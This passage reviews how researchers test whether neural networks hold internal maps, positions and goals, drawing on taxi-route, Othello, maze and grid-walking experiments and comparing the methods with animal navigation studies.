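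A low score on the compression test can also come from errors the network makes after the two routes have met. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed. In every pair, the network's activations after both routes matched the correct shared intersection, and the failures arose later, in the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved only the destination, the pass rate fell from 98% for destinations up to four moves away to 17% for those more than 60 moves away. A high score can mislead too, because a network that had barely begun training passed 40% of pairs while only 2% of its stress rides stayed on real streets.

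### Repairing the position signal

If the network fails because it loses track of its location, supplying the correct location should help. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by adding the correct intersection's feature after every move.

| Test | Normal | With the correct position added |
|---|---|---|
| Stress rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that reached the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
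| Pairs passing the compression test | 52% | 69% |

The improvement in legal turns is weaker evidence for a street map than it seems. The features encode which turns are legal, so adding the right feature would help even a network that had only a list of legal turns for each intersection. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed after the edit, perhaps because it was too weak or in the wrong layer, or because the network has other faults, such as stopping too early.

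Beckmann and colleagues have a good case that the network stores most of the street layout and that many of its failures come from losing its place. This does not contradict the measurements by Vafa and colleagues, who defined recovering the map by the network's output. Under their definition, the network must give a non-negligible probability to every valid continuation and to no others, and it does not do that. As with the two definitions of "cognitive map", part of the disagreement is about whether a map that the network cannot always use should count.

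### Good routes without a good map

The networks trained on shortest paths make the opposite point. Beckmann and colleagues applied their tests to these networks too, though in less depth.

| Training rides | Intersections identified on at least 90% of visits | Intersections where teleportation usually worked | Next intersection read correctly | Typical error when steered by the goal compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
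| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 26° |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23° |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18° |

The network that found the shortest path 97% of the time shows little sign of having an accurate street map, although it does have a usable representation of the direction to its destination. It may combine that direction with familiar stretches of route, much as an insect might combine a stored vector with remembered views. If so, a single detour can take it somewhere its learned routes do not cover.

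Some of this contrast comes from how Beckmann and colleagues read positions. In the shortest-path network, averaging identified the current intersection 54% of the time and a trained probe 92%, so a researcher who used only the averages might have missed information that was there. But teleportation worked in 20.5% of trials with the probe's features, compared with 35.5% with the averages, so the probe's accuracy alone might have led a researcher to credit this network with a good position record.

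Like the random-walk network, an animal could fail a detour test because it has lost track of where it is, even if it has a good map. This might happen to a rat that has turned many corners in a closed tunnel. Researchers could check by putting a familiar landmark at the point where the rat has to choose, positioned so that it could not serve as a beacon for the goal. If the rat then took the right path, its earlier failures would be little evidence about its map. Researchers could also test whether failures become more common the longer the rat has been travelling, as they do in the network.

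### How far to trust the view from inside

Beckmann and colleagues' paper is a preprint, and Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Most of the preprint's evidence comes from one trained network in a small world where every turn has a fixed result. Smaller networks trained on random walks gave broadly similar results, except on the street test that tracks which feature grows.

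The researchers also knew what they were looking for. They sorted the activations by the true intersection before averaging them, and matched every reading to a list of real intersections. This makes it easy to find Manhattan in the network, but hard to find anything else the network might use to organise its rides. The edits are a partial safeguard, because edits based on a label the network did not use should not change its turns in the predicted way.

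Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) had already raised a version of this problem in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, since a probe can read many quantities from a network but cannot show which of them the network uses. They proposed testing how a trained network learns a new task. For example, they trained networks on left and right moves along a row of five positions. They then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a few labelled examples. A network that relies on position should give the same label to any two sequences of moves that end in the same place.

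The transformer scored 0.48 for this consistency and an untrained one scored 0.27, on a scale where 0 is no better than an uninformative guess and 1 is perfect. Transformers trained on the board game Othello scored 0.70, no better than untrained ones at 0.71. The trained networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. Vafa and colleagues see this as a sign that the networks rely on legal moves rather than the full board. The taxi network's features also cluster by legal turns, but it can still distinguish the intersections, so clustering alone is not evidence that a network lacks a map.

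Vafa and colleagues did not include the taxi networks in their 2025 tests. A researcher could test the random-walk network by closing one street and training the network briefly on rides that approach the closure from the south. If the network plans with a single stored map, it should also avoid the street on rides that approach from the north or begin miles away. If it learns the closure only for the routes it has practised, it would keep sending other taxis down the closed street, even if a researcher could read their positions accurately from the network.

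## Finding maps, positions and goals in other networks

Researchers have also looked for maps in networks that play board games, solve mazes and follow routes on small grids. They use the same three steps as with the taxi network, each with its own pitfalls: they read a quantity from the network's internal state, change it, and check whether the output changes to match.

### The procedure and its controls

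Suppose we train a network on our bee's flights. The network takes a goal and a list of steps, such as 100 m east, and predicts the next step. None of the training flights goes directly from feeder A to feeder B. We want to know whether the network has a metric map.

The researcher should first write down what the network will do if it has a map and if it has something simpler. With a metric map, the network should leave A for B on a heading 37° west of north. If it has learned only routes, it should go by way of the hive. Without a prediction made in advance, the researcher can easily find some pattern in the activations and call it a map.

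The next step is to train a probe on some of the activations and test it on others. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A more complicated probe may compute the answer itself from raw information the network merely passed along.

Even a linear probe can mislead, so it needs three controls. One is to apply the probe directly to the input. Our bee's position is the sum of its steps east and north, so a linear probe could read it from the list of steps without any network. Another is to probe an untrained network, which still carries information about its input. This is why a probe of an untrained taxi network could estimate latitude and longitude moderately well.

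The remaining control is to shuffle the labels, giving each place the coordinates of another, and retrain the probe. Our landscape has only four places, and a linear probe can usually match four distinct states to any coordinates. If the probe does as well with the wrong coordinates as with the right ones, it has only memorised which state goes with which place. Testing the probe on places left out of training guards against the same mistake.

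A probe that passes these controls may still decode information that the network never uses. To test this, researchers edit the network's internal state and compare the effect on its output with that of a random edit of the same size, since any disturbance might change the output.

The output must also change as the content predicts. Suppose the network is at A and we change its position to B. If its goal is the hive, it should now head south instead of west, 90° further left. If its goal is release site R, it should head 22° south of east instead of north-east, 67° further right. A state that meant only "bear left" could not produce both changes.

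### What counts as a world model

Many papers on networks use the term "world model" for what the network knows about its surroundings. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition based on probes. Let w be a state of the world, α(w) what the network receives as input, and f₁ the part of the network that turns this input into activations. The activations contain a world model if there are simple functions g and φ such that

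g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

In our example, w is a flight, α(w) is the list of steps, g is the probe and φ(w) is the bee's true position. The equation holds if the probe reads the position correctly.

Decodability alone would admit trivial cases, so the definition adds further conditions. The model is learned if no equally simple function could read it from the input. It is emergent if no such function could read it from the output, which excludes a network trained to output its position. It is causal if some aspect of the output depends on it, which researchers test by editing it. A model that works only for some inputs is local, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that general-purpose systems will have only local models.

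The causal condition resembles Shea's requirement that a system exploit its internal structure. But a world model in this sense requires much less than a cognitive map. A network that kept only a home vector could meet every condition if its input gave distances and headings instead of steps east and north. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave knowledge of what actions lead to out of their definition, though an animal needs it for planning. Their term is closer to the broad definition of "cognitive map" that Bennett took from Gallistel.

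They also require evidence from inside the network, because a program could play noughts and crosses perfectly from a long table of move sequences without having what they would call a model of the game.

### A board game learned from moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million sequences of random legal moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They trained another network on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was only 0.02%, so it could not have been relying on memorised games.

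The researchers used probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer, not much better than the 27% or more for an untrained network. A nonlinear probe got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% for the untrained network.

They then edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The network's predictions, scored against the legal moves for the altered board, contained an average of 2.68 mistakes without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more impressive because the network could not have learned a response to those boards in training.

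*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself rather than read it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by changing the labels. When they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe was right for up to 99.6% of squares, compared with at most about 75% when they labelled discs as black or white. They could also change a disc's owner by adding a single vector in each layer, which left an average of only 0.10 mistakes.

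The network's code for the board is a little like an egocentric representation, since every disc switches between "mine" and "yours" when the turn passes. A researcher who looked only for "black" and "white" would have underestimated how simply the network stores the board. Someone decoding an animal's brain could make the same mistake by assuming that its map must be aligned to north.

The board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the full board right. Few squares are empty by then, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the board also changed the predicted moves in late positions, so the network seems to use both the board and a simpler rule.

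Later work has mostly confirmed that networks trained on Othello represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites evidence that even single-layer transformers encode the board linearly.

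The dispute is more about how much this shows. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) objects that the board model applies only to the game the network was trained on. In tests by Vafa and colleagues, trained Othello networks were no better than untrained ones at using the board to learn a new task. These results are compatible with those of the editing experiments, because a network can use a record of the board to choose legal moves without relying on it for other tasks.

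### Moving the goal inside a maze-solver

Editing can also reveal how a network represents its goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that is given a picture of a maze and moves a mouse towards cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes moved the mouse to the corner instead.

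In about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner, the network went to the cheese 71% of the time. It was more likely to do so if the cheese was close in a straight line, even after accounting for walking distance. This is what we would expect if the cheese worked partly as a beacon.

Halfway through the network, activations form 128 grids, called channels, that correspond roughly to the layout of the picture. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes. At the square where the two paths split, the most probable move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The first figure need not be close to 100%, because the same move is often right for two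 different cheese positions.

Raising just one of 32,768 activations was often enough to send the mouse to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for targets far from the usual route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

This is good evidence that the network uses an internal goal, but the network did not need a stored map because the whole maze was in view.

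### Mazes described in words

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) gave transformers a written list of which maze squares connect, followed by a start and a target, and had them write out the path. The two best networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. They differed mainly in how they encoded the order of the tokens.

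A probe can find only what the researcher chose to look for. Spies and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few features at a time, drawn from a large set. They then looked for features that indicated whether two squares were connected. Terry had one feature for each connection. Stan combined a feature specific to each connection with one shared by all connections, which may explain why earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes had failed.

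The researchers then switched maze connections on or off inside the network and checked whether it produced the right path for the altered maze. Adding a connection worked better than removing one. In Stan, additions worked 35% of the time and removals never did. To test a removal, the researchers had to start with a longer list of connections than any in Stan's training data, and Stan could not solve those mazes even before the removal.

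However, Stan could sometimes use an extra connection when the researchers added it internally, but not when they added one to the written list. Like the taxi network, it could fail a test for reasons other than a poor map.

When these edits work, changing one connection alters whole routes, which is one of the behavioural signatures of a map. The network has a graph of bare connections, which it assembled from a list that is still in its input. The experiment shows that the network uses this graph, but not that it can learn a maze by exploring and remember it.

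### Learning a grid by wandering or by planning

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on walks through 4 × 4 grids whose squares had random two-letter names. The names changed from grid to grid, so a network had to infer each grid's layout from the walk alone.

One network, the foraging model, learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. A second network read a walk that visited every square once and then had to produce the shortest path between two squares. The researchers made a third by training the second further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

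The foraging model also worked on larger grids, getting 98.3% of next steps right on 5 × 5 grids. The second network made no errors on its own task but scored only 3.6% on paths from one edge of a 5 × 5 grid to the opposite edge. The third found 42% of shortest paths on 5 × 5 grids and 17% on 6 × 6 grids.

The foraging model's early successes came from a simpler mechanism, a tendency to reverse its last step, which is always legal. After two or three steps, all its moves were legal. Its accuracy fell to 71% after about 11 steps, then rose above 96% beyond 30, by which time this tendency had almost disappeared.

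A linear probe could read the coordinates of a square from the foraging model with an R² of 0.15 in layer 1 and 0.93 in layer 8. Some of this information is already in the input, because counting the moves in each direction gives the distance from the start. The low R² in layer 1 suggests that the later layers compute most of it from the moves, though a comparison with an untrained network would make this clearer.

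Baumgartner and colleagues tested at which layer the network no longer depended on the list of moves. They erased its activations for all earlier directions from a chosen layer onward, while it completed a loop by naming the square where the walk had begun. For loops of 4 to 12 moves, the foraging model almost always failed when the erasure began in the early layers but was always right when it began at layer 8, so it must have stored the necessary information elsewhere by then. The two planning networks improved only gradually as the erasure began later, and they depended on the directions throughout.

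The researchers describe the foraging model as having something like a cognitive map, and the two planning networks as computing position by continual path integration. But a desert ant, which keeps only a running total of its movements, is more like the foraging model, because the planning networks add up all the movements again each time they compute position.

Besides a running total, the foraging model must store which name belongs to which position. Together these could amount to a small metric map if the network could use them to work out a course between any two squares. But the researchers trained this network only to wander, and the networks they trained to plan did not develop the same kind of code. They also did not change the foraging model's coordinates to see whether it would name the square at the new position, which would test the coordinates better than erasing the directions.

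### Reading a map from a general language model

The networks described so far learned one kind of task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI whose activations anyone can inspect. They gave it a grid drawn in text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and a goal, and asked for one move at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and in layout from empty floors to mazes.

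Turning or mirroring a grid made no significant difference to the model's success. When the way to the goal led through a locked door, the model always fetched the key first. But it also picked up the key in 17% of trials with no door to open. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Arghal and colleagues decoded a map from the model's activations just before it began its written reasoning. They used a probe to predict what was in a square from these activations and the square's coordinates. A nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time overall and 75.7% of the time on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time. They infer that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. However, their linear probe added a fixed weight for the square's row and column to a score computed from the activations, so it could not have singled out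 one square in the middle of an open floor, however the model encoded the grid.

The overall accuracy is also hard to interpret. Calling every square on the outer edge a wall and the rest open, without using the activations, would be right for nearly every square of an empty grid and about 72% of the squares in a typical 11 × 11 maze. The positions of the model and its goal are better evidence. Even on 15 × 15 grids, the probe's best guesses were less than two steps off on average. But both positions are also in the prompt, so the probe shows that the model passes their approximate values on to the activations the researchers examined.

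Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's moves against the decoded map and found that, on average, 82.5% were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded map, so the researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate internal map.

About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid. If the model acted on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than the real one. The probe may be misreading the model's state. The researchers partly agree, and show that more moves count as optimal if they allow several possible positions for the model and its goal. But allowing more positions makes it easier for any move to qualify. A bad move can also look optimal on a wrong map by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often optimal. Checking the same moves against maps decoded from other grids would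 help show how often this happens.

The edits do not settle the question. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a version of the grid in which the model or the goal was in a different position. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the move (0 of 456 attempts), while replacing them in every layer always did. But replacing every layer's activations for the whole written grid is much the same as showing the model a different grid, so it does not isolate a map.

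*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that edits to the middle layers of language models reliably shifted their answers to spatial problems, although probes could read the relevant quantities only moderately well (R² of 0.40 at most). The models mostly used different features for different spatial tasks. The paper contrasts this with biological cognitive maps, in which one representation serves many purposes, but Wehner and Menzel disagree about whether insects have such a representation.

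Companies usually keep the activations of their most capable models private, so outside researchers cannot inspect those models in this way, but they can still test behaviour. Arghal and colleagues informally tried GPT-5.1-Thinking, now an older model, on grids that it could see only as it explored them. It backtracked needlessly and moved towards dead ends it had already seen. It may have had no good map, or it may have had one and not used it when choosing its next step.

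### What the two fields can borrow from each other

Several of the tests for animals have close equivalents in networks.

| Test | With an animal | With a network |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Carry a bee to a new release site | Replace the internal record of one position with that of another |
| Conflicting cues | Slow the bee's clock so that the sun and the landmarks disagree | Edit the position or board while the true moves remain in the input |
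| Changed goal | Feed half the pigeons before release | Edit the goal signal and leave the position alone |
| Simpler mechanisms | Rule out beacons, dead reckoning and habit | Rule out reversing the last move, memorised routes and lists of legal moves |

Conflicting cues are a particular problem when editing transformers, because later layers can still use information from the input. When Li and colleagues changed the representation of a disc in one layer of Othello-GPT, the next layer sometimes changed it back, so they had to repeat the edit in each later layer. Something similar may explain why single-layer edits failed in GPT-OSS-20B. An edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the edited state was irrelevant, just as a clock-shifted bee that flies straight home may still have a sun compass.

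Networks are easier to study than animals in other ways. A researcher can read every activation in a network, but only a small sample of an animal's neurons. The researcher can also run the same network twice from the same state, with and without an edit. Cheeseman and colleagues had to compare different bees, because a bee learns something from every release. Still, results from thousands of trials on one network may not hold for another. The networks Stan and Terry learned the same task but stored its connections differently.

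It also helps to know what a network was trained on. Li and colleagues could remove a quarter of all possible Othello games from the training data, whereas nobody knows where an adult bat flew before researchers tagged it. This advantage is smaller with general language models. OpenAI has not released the training data for GPT-OSS-20B, so outsiders cannot check how many grid puzzles the data contained.

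Some assumptions from animal research do not apply to networks. Biologists have good reason to suspect dead reckoning when an ant or a hamster gets home, because they have observed it in those animals under controlled conditions. A network starts with random weights and may never develop it. A network's errors may also have different causes from an animal's. An ant has to measure its direction, whereas a network that receives the word "north" as input gets the direction without error. If the network misjudges its position after a long route, the error must come from how it processes the route.

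Networks also differ from animals in motivation. Unlike a rat that avoids an unfamiliar alley, a grid-walking network has no body to protect, and it has no hunger unless someone builds in an equivalent. But its habits can still hide what it has learned, as they did when the maze-solver went to the corner instead of the cheese.
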